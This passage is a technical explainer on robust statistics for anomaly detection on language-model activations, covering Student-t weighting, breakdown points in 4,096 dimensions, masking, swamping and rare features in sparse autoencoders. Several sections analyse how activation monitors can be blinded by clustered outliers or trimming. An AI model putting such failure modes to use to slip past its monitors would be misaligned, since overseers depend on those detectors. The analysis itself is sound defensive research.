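which is the multivariate Student-t density. The matrix $\Sigma$ is its scale matrix. The covariance is $\nu/(\nu-2)$ times as large, or twice $\Sigma$ when $\nu=4$.

Nobody observes $u$, but the integrand shows what to expect of it once $x$ is known. As a function of $u$ it is another gamma density, with shape $(\nu+d)/2$ and rate $(\nu+\delta^2)/2$, and its mean is

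$$w=\frac{\nu+d}{\nu+\delta^2}$$

This is the weight of the observation in the fit. The algorithm starts from a rough mean and scale matrix, computes every weight, and then updates

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i w_i(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The average squared distance for two-dimensional Gaussian data is $\delta^2=2$. With $\nu=4$ and $d=2$, a point at that distance gets weight $6/6=1$, while a point at $\delta^2=100$ gets weight $6/104\approx0.06$.

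The weight protects the mean better than it protects the scale matrix. A point's pull on the mean is $w$ times its deviation, and this product falls towards zero as the point moves away. Its contribution to the scale matrix involves $w\delta^2$, which levels off at $\nu+d$. In the two-dimensional example that limit is 6, three times the contribution of an average point. The limit is a serious weakness in high dimensions.

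### Studentising flows

The same substitution works inside a neural network. A normalising flow is a network that models a distribution by transforming data, through invertible steps, into vectors that should follow a simple base distribution, usually a Gaussian. *Robust model training and generalisation with Studentising flows* (Alexanderson and Henter, 2020) replaced the Gaussian with a multivariate Student-t distribution and left the rest of the network unchanged.

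One effect of a Student-t base is similar to gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient in each training step. Clipping can change the solution, because the best fit is where the gradients average to zero, and capping some of them moves that point. Using a Student-t limits the influence of outliers while keeping ordinary maximum likelihood. On 64-by-64-pixel photographs of faces, the flow with a Gaussian base trained stably at a learning rate (step size) of 0.0001 but did not converge at 0.0005 or above. Clipping and a Student-t base with $\nu=50$ each made training work at 0.001, so in this test the Student-t could replace clipping but was not clearly better.

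Alexanderson and Henter also trained flows on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with and without 1% of foreign images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of natural photographs. They scored each flow by its average negative log-likelihood on test images, where lower is better. With clean training data, adding the foreign images to the test set raised the Gaussian flow's score from 1.16 to 1.63, but raised the score of the Student-t flow with $\nu=50$ only from 1.13 to 1.26. Since 1% of the images caused the whole increase, the foreign images must have averaged about 48 under the Gaussian flow and about 14 under the Student-t flow.

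That improvement came from a milder penalty on outliers at test time, so it does not show that the Student-t protected the network's parameters from bad training data. The relevant comparison is between flows trained on clean images and flows trained on contaminated ones, with both tested on clean images. In that comparison, the Gaussian flow's score barely worsened, from 1.16 to 1.17. Gradient clipping during training may already have protected it enough.

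### Factor models and deep mixtures

Lee and Lee (2020), in *Robust Sparse Bayesian Infinite Factor Models*, made the factor model $x=\mu+\Lambda z+\varepsilon$ robust by giving each observation one random scale that applies to both its factors $z$ and its noise $\varepsilon$. Leaving aside the terms from their prior, the loadings for dimension $j$ then come from a weighted regression on the factors:

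$$\lambda_j=\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i z_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i w_i\,(x_{ij}-\mu_j)\,z_i$$

The same weights multiply the squared residuals in the estimate of each noise variance. An observation with weight 0.06 therefore counts 6% as much as an ordinary one in every part of the model. Lee and Lee report that this model estimates covariance better than a Gaussian factor model on simulated heavy-tailed data.

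A single scale also has a less obvious consequence. When the factors are known, the expected scale of an observation with $k$ factors is

$$\frac{\nu+d+k}{\nu+\text{(squared noise)}+z^\top z}$$

with the noise measured in units of its own standard deviation. Suppose $\nu=4$, $d=20$ and $k=2$. A typical observation has squared noise of 20 and $z^\top z=2$, and gets weight 1. If one factor is 10 standard deviations from zero while the noise stays ordinary, the weight falls to 26/125, or 0.21. The factor model explains this observation perfectly well, but treats it as an outlier because one of its factors is unusually strong.

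Wu and McLachlan (2026), in *Robust Deep Mixture Models*, extended the idea to several levels of hidden variables. In their model, a small set of factors generates a larger set, which generates the data. (These levels are layers of the statistical model, not of a neural network.) Each level has several components, each with its own loadings and noise, and a pathway consists of one component from each level. Given its pathway, each observation has one random scale that multiplies the variances at every level. Integrating out that scale gives an exact multivariate Student-t distribution for the pathway.

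Earlier robust models gave each level its own scale, so an observation could lose weight at the level where it was unusual and keep full weight elsewhere. With a shared scale, it loses weight at every level. This is sensible if the whole record is corrupt, but if only one level is unusual, the model also discards good information from the others. Wu and McLachlan did not compare the two designs directly. They mainly compared their model with the deep Gaussian mixture, which has the same levels and components but no random scale.

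They ran 500 simulations per setting, each with 1,000 observations in 20 dimensions, and measured how many observations each model assigned to the wrong first-level group. In one experiment the data came from the robust model itself. With $\nu=3$ the Gaussian mixture misclassified 37.7% and the robust one 4.5%. By $\nu=5.5$ the gap had shrunk to 2.5% against 1.2%. In another, they started from milder data ($\nu=10$) and added heavy-tailed noise to whole vectors:

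| Share of vectors with added noise | Errors, Gaussian mixture | Errors, robust mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 32.4% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 5.3% |

The robust model estimated the degrees of freedom, $\nu$, which fell from 10.2 on clean data to 2.85 at 50% contamination. Estimating $\nu$ helped here, but Alexanderson and Henter caution that in theory doing so is not robust to gross outliers. Lee and Lee fixed $\nu$ at a small value because their data contained little information about it.

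Wu and McLachlan tested robust and Gaussian models on 182 gene measurements from 104 tumours of two kinds. The best robust model misclassified 3 tumours and the best Gaussian model 31, but they had chosen both models by how well they matched the true labels. Selecting by BIC, a criterion that balances fit against complexity and needs no labels, gives 6 errors for the robust model and 40 for the Gaussian, so the robust model's advantage did not depend on selecting with the labels. On a set of 178 wines, the Gaussian mixture made only one error, which left little room for improvement, and the robust mixture made none.

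### Heavy tails in 4,096 dimensions

Simulations of fitting a Student-t distribution to data with outliers are encouraging at 20 dimensions, but the results may not carry over to neural network activations. A layer of LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and the weight formula behaves very differently at that size.

In a Student-t fit with $\nu=4$, the weight of a vector with one coordinate 30 standard deviations from the mean and the rest ordinary depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, its squared distance is about 901 and its weight is 6/905, or 0.007. In 4,096 dimensions, the other coordinates contribute about 4,095, so the squared distance is about 4,995 and the extreme coordinate lowers the weight only slightly, to 4,100/4,999, or 0.82. If 1% of vectors deviate like this, half in each direction, the ordinary variance of that coordinate rises from 1 to 10, and the Student-t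 estimate rises to 9.8.

A short argument shows how much contamination the scale matrix can withstand. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the vectors lies far out along one line, and let $v$ be the current estimate of the variance along it. Because $w\delta^2$ never exceeds $\nu+d$, these vectors can add at most $\varepsilon(\nu+d)v$ to the next estimate of $v$. If $\varepsilon(\nu+d)$ is below 1, the estimate has a ceiling however far out they lie. If it is above 1, the bad vectors can sustain any variance at all. Dümbgen and Tyler (2005), in *On the Breakdown Properties of some Multivariate M-Functionals*, proved that the breakdown point of the Student-t estimates of mean and scale is exactly

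$$\frac{1}{\nu+d}$$

for whole-number $\nu\ge1$ and data with a smooth distribution. At $\nu=4$ and $d=4{,}096$, this is 1 in 4,100, or 0.024%. In a sample of 100,000 activations, 25 bad ones can be enough.

Making the tails heavier by lowering $\nu$ to 1 changes the bound only to 1 in 4,097. The same problem affects all M-estimators that weight each observation by its Mahalanobis distance. *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014) cites Maronna's result that no such estimator of mean and scatter has a breakdown point above $1/(d+1)$, and attributes the low value to the scatter part. For regression, Gagnon and Hayashi's results suggest a higher breakdown point, near $1/(\nu+1)$, or 20% with $\nu=4$, when the sample is large relative to the number of predictors. Each residual in regression is a single number, so an extreme value is not combined with thousands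 of ordinary ones.

A breakdown point describes the worst case. Dümbgen and Tyler also showed that only contamination concentrated near a low-dimensional subspace, such as a line or a plane, causes breakdown. For a closely related estimator by Tyler, contamination that avoids all subspaces with fewer than $r$ dimensions causes breakdown only if it makes up a share of at least $r/d$. Wu and McLachlan added noise in all directions at once, which explains how their model could cope with 50% contamination in 20 dimensions, where the bound for a single Student-t with $\nu=4$ is 4.2%.

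Massive activations are much closer to the worst case. They occur in the same few dimensions and in nearly fixed proportions, so they lie almost exactly on a line. If each 1,000-token text has one, they make up 0.1% of a layer's activations, about four times the breakdown point. If they lie 1,000 standard deviations out and everything else is Gaussian, the ordinary variance along that line is about 1,000 times its normal value, and the Student-t estimate is still about 760 times. Leaving out the first position would work far better for describing ordinary tokens.

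Reducing the dimension first also raises the bound, to 1 in 54 for a fit in 50 dimensions with $\nu=4$. But if the 50 directions come from ordinary PCA, the massive activations will already have influenced them.

### Estimators with a high breakdown point

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) leaves suspected outliers out altogether. It searches for the subset of $h$ observations, usually a little over half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This is the most compact subset of that size, because the determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the ellipsoid that the covariance describes. The raw estimates are the subset's mean and a rescaled version of its covariance. A second step usually uses these to compute Mahalanobis distances, removes observations that are still far away, and recalculates the mean and covariance from the rest. Outliers can inflate an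 ordinary covariance estimate so much that their own distances look normal, a problem known as masking. The MCD avoids this by excluding distant points from the first estimate.

According to *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, the MCD with the best choice of $h$ reaches the highest breakdown point possible for a scatter estimator that adjusts correctly to rotation and stretching of the data. For $n$ activations in $d$ dimensions, this breakdown point is about $(n-d+1)/(2n)$. In 4,096 dimensions, it is 48% for 100,000 activations and 30% for 10,000.

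The best subset is hard to find. One hundred observations have about $10^{29}$ subsets of size 51, so practical algorithms can only search for a good one. In 2005, Dümbgen and Tyler considered even approximate algorithms for such estimators feasible only in low dimensions. In *Robust Processing and Learning*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) date efficient methods for high-dimensional robust statistics to around 2016.

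The spatial sign covariance matrix requires much less computation but gives up the requirement about stretching. It subtracts a robust centre from each observation, scales the result to length 1, and averages the products as usual, so every vector contributes the same total amount. In the example with 0.1% massive activations, the variance along their line is about five times that of an ordinary direction, rather than 760 times. Gao and colleagues scale activations to length 1 before training a sparse autoencoder, which gives similar protection. However, this scaling discards all information about length, and the matrix distorts the relative sizes of the variances. *Breakdown points of penalized and hybrid M-estimators of covariance* (2020) introduces hybrids that keep the high breakdown point and allow some tuning for precision. It also shows that adding a penalty to an ordinary M-estimator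 can raise its breakdown point, so the limit of roughly one over the dimension does not apply to every weighted fit.

### Robust PCA and weights for single entries

All the methods so far judge whole vectors. Robust PCA instead looks for bad entries in the data matrix $Y$, which has one row per activation and one column per dimension. In the version that Candès and colleagues proposed in 2011, it splits the matrix into $Y=L+S$, where $L$ has low rank, meaning that a few directions describe all its rows, and $S$ is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The usual way to find them is to minimise

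$$\lVert L\rVert_* + \lambda\lVert S\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=Y$$

The first term is the sum of the singular values of $L$, which favours low rank, and the second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$. Under suitable conditions, this method recovers both $L$ and $S$ exactly.

Massive activations are a borderline case for this method, because a value that recurs in one column forms a matrix that is both sparse and low-rank. Suppose one column of a million-row matrix contains the value $a$ in 1,000 rows and zero elsewhere. With the usual setting $\lambda=1/\sqrt{n}$, placing these values in $S$ adds $a$ to the objective being minimized, while placing them in $L$ adds about $32a$. Considered on their own, these values should therefore end up in $S$, and $L$ should describe the ordinary activations.

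Hilder, Hogg and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heteroskedastic Matrix Factorization*, combine PCA with a Student-t for each entry. Their algorithm alternates between fitting $K$ directions by weighted least squares and giving each entry the weight

$$w=\frac{Q^2}{Q^2+r^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $r$ is the residual of the entry, $\sigma$ its known measurement error and $Q$ a threshold that the user sets. With $Q=5$, a residual 30 times the measurement error gets weight 0.03, however many other entries the vector has. In 4,096 dimensions a single Student-t weight for the whole vector would be 0.82. The advantage depends on the coordinate axes, because the same deviation spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates would be less than half a standard deviation in each, and the weights would hardly change. That suits massive activations, which lie along a few axes, better than anomalies in arbitrary directions.

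Hilder and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 simulated stellar spectra with 1,200 pixels each, built from five patterns. They added 40 entirely abnormal spectra, corrupted 0.4% of all pixels at random, and placed extreme values at a few fixed pixels in 30% of the spectra. Ordinary PCA used most of its components on noise and outliers. The method of Candès and colleagues gave smooth components but missed the absorption lines, while the new method recovered all five patterns. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. Half the spectra also had missing segments, which the older methods received as zeros, and only some of the competitors could use the known measurement errors.

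They then fitted 999,645 real spectra from the Gaia space telescope, which took nine minutes on one graphics processor. Each spectrum has 2,321 pixels, which makes this the closest of these tests to the size of a language model's activations. But activations come without known measurement errors, so an analyst would first have to robustly estimate the normal spread of each dimension.

To choose settings for the Gaia fit, Hilder and colleagues scored each combination of $K$ and $Q$ by how closely the weighted residuals on held-out spectra resembled standard Gaussian noise. A model with two directions and $Q=2$ scored best because it treated most of the data as outliers, but its unweighted squared residuals averaged 12.7 times what measurement error would produce. The researchers instead chose 16 directions and $Q=7.5$, which had the second-best score and squared residuals only 1.1 times the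 expected size.

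## When robustness hides anomalies and when it reveals them

Many anomalies are extreme points, and a robust model can detect them. Robust fitting gives extreme points little weight, but a point with little weight in the fit can still get a high anomaly score.

Robust fits generally give outliers low weight, although in 4,096 dimensions a Student-t fit may still give a clear outlier a weight of 0.82. The weights determine how much each point contributes to the estimated mean and covariance. Most detectors then score each point by its distance from those estimates, without using the weights. Giving an extreme point less weight therefore raises its anomaly score rather than hiding it, because the point no longer pulls the mean towards itself or inflates the variance as much.

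### Masking

A sample of ten values contains the whole numbers from −4 to 4 and an outlier of 1,000. A value's usual outlier score is its z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The mean here is 100 and the standard deviation (dividing by $n-1$) is 316, so the outlier has a z-score of 2.85. A rule that flags anything beyond 3 would miss it. The rule would also miss an outlier of a million, because the z-score would still be 2.85.

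This is masking: outliers distort the fit so much that they no longer look unusual. To see where the number comes from, suppose that $n-1$ values are 0 and one is $a$. The mean is $a/n$ and the standard deviation works out to $a/\sqrt n$, so the z-score of the outlier is

$$\frac{a-a/n}{a/\sqrt n}=\frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}$$

and $a$ has cancelled. Shiffler showed that no z-score in a sample of $n$ values can exceed this ceiling, which is 2.85 for ten values. A rule that flags values more than four standard deviations out can never flag anything in a sample of fewer than 18.

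Using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead gives the outlier a much higher score. The median of the ten values is 0.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, which makes the MAD agree with the standard deviation on Gaussian data, gives 3.7. The outlier's score is therefore 999.5/3.7, or about 270. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example with five measurements of a length, one of them recorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. Its z-score is 1.79, the ceiling for five values, while its robust score is 1,277.5.

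Several outliers mask one another even more. With two values of 1,000 added to the numbers from −4 to 4, each gets a z-score of only 2.02. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its documentation for an outlier test that masking can occur when the analyst sets the test to look for fewer outliers than there are.

A large sample removes the problem for a single outlier in one dimension, because the ceiling on its z-score rises with $n$, but not for a group of outliers in many dimensions. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data sits together at one distant point, the squared z-score of each member along that direction is about $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, however far out the point is. For 1% of the data that is 99. Suppose the data have 4,096 independent Gaussian dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary activation then has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about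 91, so the extra 99 raises the group's distances by only about one standard deviation. The AUROC would be about 0.78 even if the group lay a million standard deviations from the ordinary activations. Estimating the mean and covariance from the ordinary activations alone would separate the two perfectly. A Student-t fit would not, because 1% is far above its breakdown point of 0.024% in this many dimensions.

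The same effect appears in real datasets with only a few dimensions. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, including three dinosaurs with large bodies and small brains. The dinosaurs stretch the ordinary covariance ellipse so far that they fall near its edge, but they lie well outside the MCD ellipse. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* reports that, in a set of wines with 13 measurements each, seven wines clearly stand out by robust distance and none do by ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

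### Swamping

Swamping is the reverse error, in which outliers distort the fit so much that ordinary points look unusual. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to predict one coordinate of an activation, $y$, from another, $x$. Nine cases lie on the line $y=x$, with $x$ running from −4 to 4, and a tenth lies at $x=30$, $y=0$. The tenth case reduces the least-squares slope from 1 to 0.07. The analyst knows from earlier work that errors normally have a standard deviation of 1 and flags any residual larger than 2.5.

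| Case | Residual from least squares | Residual from the line $y=x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x=-4$ | −3.5 | 0 |
| $x=-3$ | −2.6 | 0 |
| $x=3$ | 3.0 | 0 |
| $x=4$ | 3.9 | 0 |
| $x=30$ (outlier) | −1.9 | −30 |

Least squares flags four ordinary cases (swamping) and misses the outlier (masking). A robust regression that fits the majority of cases flags only the outlier.

Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026) ran a larger version of this test in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*. They simulated 200 cases, 20 of them outliers, with ten predictors and ten responses. They measured residuals from each fit in units of the true error covariance, so any difference had to come from the fitted coefficients. With least squares, several outliers stayed below the detection threshold and many clean cases exceeded it. With the robust fit, all 20 outliers exceeded the threshold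 and almost all clean cases stayed below it.

### Low weight as evidence of an anomaly

In a Student-t fit, a point's weight falls as its Mahalanobis distance $\delta$ rises, so the points with the lowest weights are those with the largest distances. An analyst can therefore use low weight as the anomaly score instead of distance.

Hilder and colleagues flagged 1,559 stellar spectra with unusually low weights in their fit to the full Gaia sample and inspected every one. In a separate fit to cool, dim stars, they found a star whose emission lines rose less than 1% above the expected level, about the size of the noise in a single pixel. The lines are practically invisible in the raw spectrum but stand out once the reconstruction is subtracted.

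A sharper objection comes from *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation* (2026), which states that robust losses such as Huber and Student-t make training tolerant of bad data but cannot identify which observations are corrupted. This is too strong, since residuals and weights already rank the observations. They do not, however, give the probability that an observation is corrupted. The paper's alternative is a mixture in which a hidden switch makes each example either clean or corrupted. In general form, if $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of the observed label in the two cases and $\pi$ is the prior chance of corruption, the loss and the probability of corruption are

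$$L=-\log\big[(1-\pi)p_0+\pi p_1\big],\qquad c=\frac{\pi p_1}{(1-\pi)p_0+\pi p_1}$$

Differentiating the loss with respect to $\log p_0$ shows that each example trains the clean model with weight $1-c$, where $c$ is the estimated probability that the example is corrupted. A weight of 0.02 therefore means an estimated 98% chance of corruption. On CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels, $c$ separated clean examples from corrupted ones without supervision, and the method outperformed four robust losses when 20% to 60% of the data were contaminated.

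### Heavy tails and the ranking of cases

Heavy tails change nothing about the ranking of cases when the score is the density of a single fixed Student-t. The negative log-density is

$$-\log p(x)=\frac{\nu+d}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{\delta^2}{\nu}\Big)+\text{constant}$$

and it always rises with $\delta$. For a given mean and scale matrix, a Student-t with any $\nu$ ranks cases in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance, and so does a Gaussian. The AUROC and the FPR95 depend only on that order, so they are identical too. If a detector improves after someone replaces a Gaussian with a Student-t, the improvement must come from a better estimate of the mean and scale, because the shape of the tail cannot have contributed.

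The result fails when the score depends on anything other than $\delta$. For example, a normalising flow's log-density also includes a term for how much the network stretches space around the input, and the balance between that term and the distance depends on the tail. Changing the tail can therefore change the ranking in the flows of Alexanderson and Henter, even if the transformation is fixed.

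Adding scores from several layers or tokens also breaks the equivalence. Suppose a detector uses four layers with two dimensions each, and an ordinary input's squared distance averages 2 in each layer. Input A has a squared distance of 40 in one layer and 2 in the other three. Input B has 10 in all four. Gaussian scores total 23 for A and 20 for B, so A looks more anomalous. Student-t scores with $\nu=4$ total 10.8 for A and 15.0 for B, so B looks more anomalous. Student-t sums give less weight than Gaussian sums to anomalies concentrated in one place, such as a single trigger word, and more weight to moderate deviations spread over many layers or tokens.

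In a mixture model, a point's density depends on the components' widths as well as their distances from the point. Suppose a one-dimensional mixture has two equally common components, a narrow one at 0 with scale 1 and a wide one at 20 with scale 4. Point P is at −6, six scale units from the narrow component, and point Q is at 38, 4.5 scale units from the wide one. With Gaussian components, P is much less probable than Q. With Student-t components and $\nu=4$, Q's density is about a quarter lower than P's. A Gaussian tail falls so fast that distance in scale units largely determines the density, while a Student-t tail falls slowly enough that the wide component's lower peak can reverse the ranking.

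In *Towards a Unified Framework of Clustering-based Anomaly Detection*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder together with a ten-component Student-t mixture on its internal representation, excluding the least probable 1% of points from each update. Across 30 datasets, the full method had an average rank of 4.2 among the detectors compared. Including every point in the updates worsened this to 5.0, and using Gaussian components worsened it to 6.2. The comparison with Gaussian components favours heavy tails, but changing the components affected the autoencoder's training, the mixture's fit and the anomaly score, so it doesn't show which of these mattered. Their formula also uses the exponent of a one-dimensional Student-t for a representation with many dimensions, which gives it heavier tails than a true multivariate Student-t.

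### Thresholds and false alarms

The tail also matters when an analyst converts a distance threshold into a probability. In two dimensions, an ordinary point has a squared distance above $\delta^2$ with probability $e^{-\delta^2/2}$ under a Gaussian and $(1+\delta^2/\nu)^{-\nu/2}$ under a Student-t. At $\delta^2=27.6$, the Gaussian probability is one in a million. If the data follow a Student-t with $\nu=4$, the probability is 1.6%, and a monitor would raise about 16,000 false alarms per million ordinary inputs instead of one.

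The usual threshold for robust distances is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, which assumes that ordinary data are Gaussian. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets its threshold this way after fitting the MCD separately for each action an agent can take. According to *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, this threshold often flags too many points, and an F-distribution gives a better approximation in small samples.

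Hilder and colleagues directly tested how the tail parameter affects detection. On their 8,000 simulated spectra, they varied the threshold $Q$, which sets how large a residual must be before its weight falls much, from 0.5 to 10, and the number of fitted directions from 3 to 7 (the true number was 5). They measured detection by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are anomalies) and recall (the share of anomalies that the detector flags). With at least five directions, results were similar for $Q$ of about 3 or more. When $Q$ was below 3, there were many more false alarms.

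The fixed cutoff can account for most of the false alarms, so they are weak evidence that excessive robustness harms detection. The researchers flagged a spectrum if the median weight of its pixels was below 0.9. A weight of $Q^2/(Q^2+r^2)$, with the residual $r$ in units of measurement error, falls below 0.9 when $|r|$ exceeds $Q/3$. At $Q=2$ the cutoff is a median absolute residual of 0.67, which is also the median for pure Gaussian noise, so about half of all normal spectra would be flagged. At $Q=5$ the cutoff is 1.67, and hardly any would be. For a given fit, changing $Q$ does not change how the spectra rank by median weight.

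### Altering the activation before scoring it

Robustness hides anomalies when an analyst applies it to the activation being scored. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent dimensions and one coordinate is 30 standard deviations from its mean. That coordinate adds 900 to a squared distance that normally has a standard deviation of about 91, so the anomaly is obvious. If the detector first clips every coordinate at three standard deviations, the same coordinate adds only 9, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

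Some robust transformations change extreme values more than clipping does. The "wrapping" function that Centofanti and colleagues describe leaves standardised values between −1.5 and 1.5 unchanged, shrinks larger ones towards zero, and sets anything beyond ±4 to exactly zero. This works well in fitting, where the aim is to remove the influence of extreme values. Applied to a new activation, however, it would make a coordinate 30 standard deviations out look average. Scaling each activation to length 1 also erases any anomaly that consists only of unusual length.

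A robust summary of many scores can also hide anomalies. A median over tokens barely changes when one token in a thousand is anomalous, and Hilder and colleagues point out that a median over pixels can miss a spectrum with a single unusual line. For the real spectra they used the 1st percentile of the weights, which a few odd pixels can change.

### Deleting a rare but legitimate group

A robust fit may also discard rare cases that belong in the data. Suppose 99.5% of a language model's normal inputs are English and 0.5% are Korean, and an analyst trims the most distant 1% before fitting. This removes the Korean inputs from the reference data, so later Korean inputs get anomaly scores around 50, while English inputs score below 10. Suppose real anomalies score 30. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of inputs, the threshold has to be above 50, and the monitor misses every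 anomaly. The AUROC would still be 0.995, because the anomalies score higher than the 99.5% of normal inputs that are English. A sparse autoencoder that has lost a rare feature can cause a similar problem.

Hilder and colleagues describe a sample with four types of star, numbering 100, 100, 50 and 10. If their model has enough directions, it uses some to describe the ten rare stars and treats those stars as normal, but with fewer it fits the common types and flags the rest. They see no principled statistical way to choose between these outcomes from the data alone, because the choice depends on which structure the investigator considers interesting. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a star cluster in which four giants pull a least-squares line away from the other stars. The giants are measured correctly but belong to a different population, and the authors recommend investigating such points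 rather than simply deleting them.

The amount of training data trimmed may matter less than expected. Many robust detectors require an estimate of the share of anomalies in the training data. In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) supplied wrong estimates on six benchmark datasets and found that this did not harm performance and sometimes improved it. When Fang and colleagues varied the excluded share on one dataset, the best values tended to be below the true share of anomalies. Trimming less also keeps more of any rare legitimate group in the data used to fit the model.

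### Outliers that a flexible model learns to reconstruct

Robust weighting protects a fit only from points with large residuals. A model with enough capacity can learn to reconstruct an outlier well, and the outlier then has a small residual, full weight and a low anomaly score. In the extreme case, a PCA with as many directions as dimensions reproduces every point perfectly, so all residuals are zero and no point stands out. When Hilder and colleagues used 64 directions on the Gaia spectra, the squared residuals were on average slightly smaller than measurement error alone would produce, a sign that the model had started to fit noise.

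Autoencoders are especially prone to this because they can learn complicated patterns from few examples. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) reports that they are very sensitive to even slight contamination of the training set. In *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators* (2019), models had to learn one handwritten digit and detect the other nine, but up to 10% of the training images showed those other digits. Most methods did well on clean data but got worse quickly as that percentage rose.

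*Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) measures how well models detect attacks in computer networks when their training data also contains attacks. When attacks made up 12% of the training data, an autoencoder's F1 score fell from 93.8% to 69.9%. The score of DAGMM, which fits a Gaussian mixture to an autoencoder's compressed output, fell from 93.8% to 40.7%. The paper attributes DAGMM's fall to attacks that shifted the density estimate until normal traffic lay in low-density regions, which is swamping in a density model. DUAD, which re-examines its training data and appears to discard some of the attacks, was much less affected by contamination.

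Simpler models often degrade less under contamination. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared detectors with up to 10% contamination. On clean data, an autoencoder for time series did best, with an F1 of 0.88, while PCA reached about 0.81. Contamination changed the ranking substantially. PCA's performance changed little, and the autoencoders came out in the middle, so flexibility alone does not determine how fragile a detector is.

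A heavy-tailed loss can make a flexible model less likely to learn outliers. *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter* (2026) trains a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic type of autoencoder, on radar echoes from the sea. Occasional spikes in the echoes would dominate a Gaussian loss, and the network would use capacity to reproduce them. A Student-t loss reduces their influence, which should help the model learn the background more accurately. This protection works only while the spikes have large residuals, because their weight rises again if the network learns to reproduce them.

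### Anomalies that form a cluster

Every robust method must distinguish the normal majority from the rest, which becomes impossible when there are too many anomalies. Centofanti and colleagues note that methods which judge whole cases require at least half of them to be clean. Otherwise the contamination could be the majority pattern. Scattered errors can reach that limit even when they are rare, because a single wrong coordinate contaminates the whole activation vector. If one coordinate in 10,000 is wrong at random, about a third of all 4,096-dimensional activations contain an error, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, 98% do.

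A detector that compares each case only with its nearest neighbours can fail with far fewer anomalies. If it uses ten neighbours, eleven similar anomalies are enough to make one another look normal. Goodge et al. (2022), in *ARES*, tested a detector that compares an autoencoder's error on each input with its errors on similar training inputs. They added anomalies to a training set of handwritten digits and varied the number of neighbours:

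| Anomalies in training set | AUROC, 10 neighbours | AUROC, 100 neighbours | AUROC, 500 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.976 |
| 0.5% | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| 1% | 0.825 | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.907 | 0.933 | 0.930 |

The number of neighbours hardly matters with clean data, but at 1% contamination the smallest neighbourhood does much worse than larger ones, which dilute the anomalies. The result for ten neighbours is worse at 1% than at 2%, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

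The arrangement of the anomalies matters as well as their number. *RoSAS* (2023) varied contamination from 0% to 8% on eleven datasets. Performance generally fell, but most detectors remained stable on some datasets, possibly because the added anomalies were isolated points that the detectors could easily filter out. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) found that three established detectors often deteriorated significantly on image benchmarks with contamination of up to 20%.

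A cluster of anomalies may also lie inside the normal range, where neither a robust nor an ordinary distance will find it. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, argue that distance-based methods suit anomalies in the extreme tails, and that the remaining hard cases are rare and overlap with normal data. Their method compares a whole batch of data with a clean reference set and looks for places where the batch has too many or too few points. It learns a function $f$ that approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, by minimising

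$$L=\sum_{x\in\text{reference}}w\,\big(e^{f(x)}-1\big)-\sum_{x\in\text{batch}}f(x)$$

where $w$ corrects for the different sizes of the two sets. They build $f$ from a small number of Gaussian bumps that compete for different regions, so that even a narrow excess can attract one. To judge whether the result is significant, they repeat the procedure on resampled clean data. They report significant detections in representations with thousands of dimensions. For this test a cluster of similar anomalies is an advantage, because it creates a local excess, whereas a single anomaly in an ordinary position would leave nothing to find.

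## Rare features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to miss rare features even when trained on clean data, because a feature that seldom occurs has little effect on the average error. If an SAE misses a rare feature, anyone using the SAE to monitor a network will have no feature that represents the rare event.

### Frequency and strength

Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$, and is orthogonal to all other features. Leaving it out adds $a^2$ to the squared error on those tokens, and therefore $p\,a^2$ to the average over all tokens. A feature with $p=0.01$ and $a=1$ adds 0.01. A feature with $p=0.000001$ and $a=10$ adds 0.0001, a hundred times less, although it is ten times stronger when active.

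With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength, including the feature lowers the average loss by $p\,(a-\lambda/2)^2$ if its strength $a$ is above $\lambda/2$, so the reduction is still proportional to the feature's frequency $p$. An unlimited dictionary could include every feature that lowers the loss, but real dictionaries have a fixed number of places, so training favours the features that lower it most.

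A robust loss puts rare features at a further disadvantage, because it reduces the contribution of large errors:

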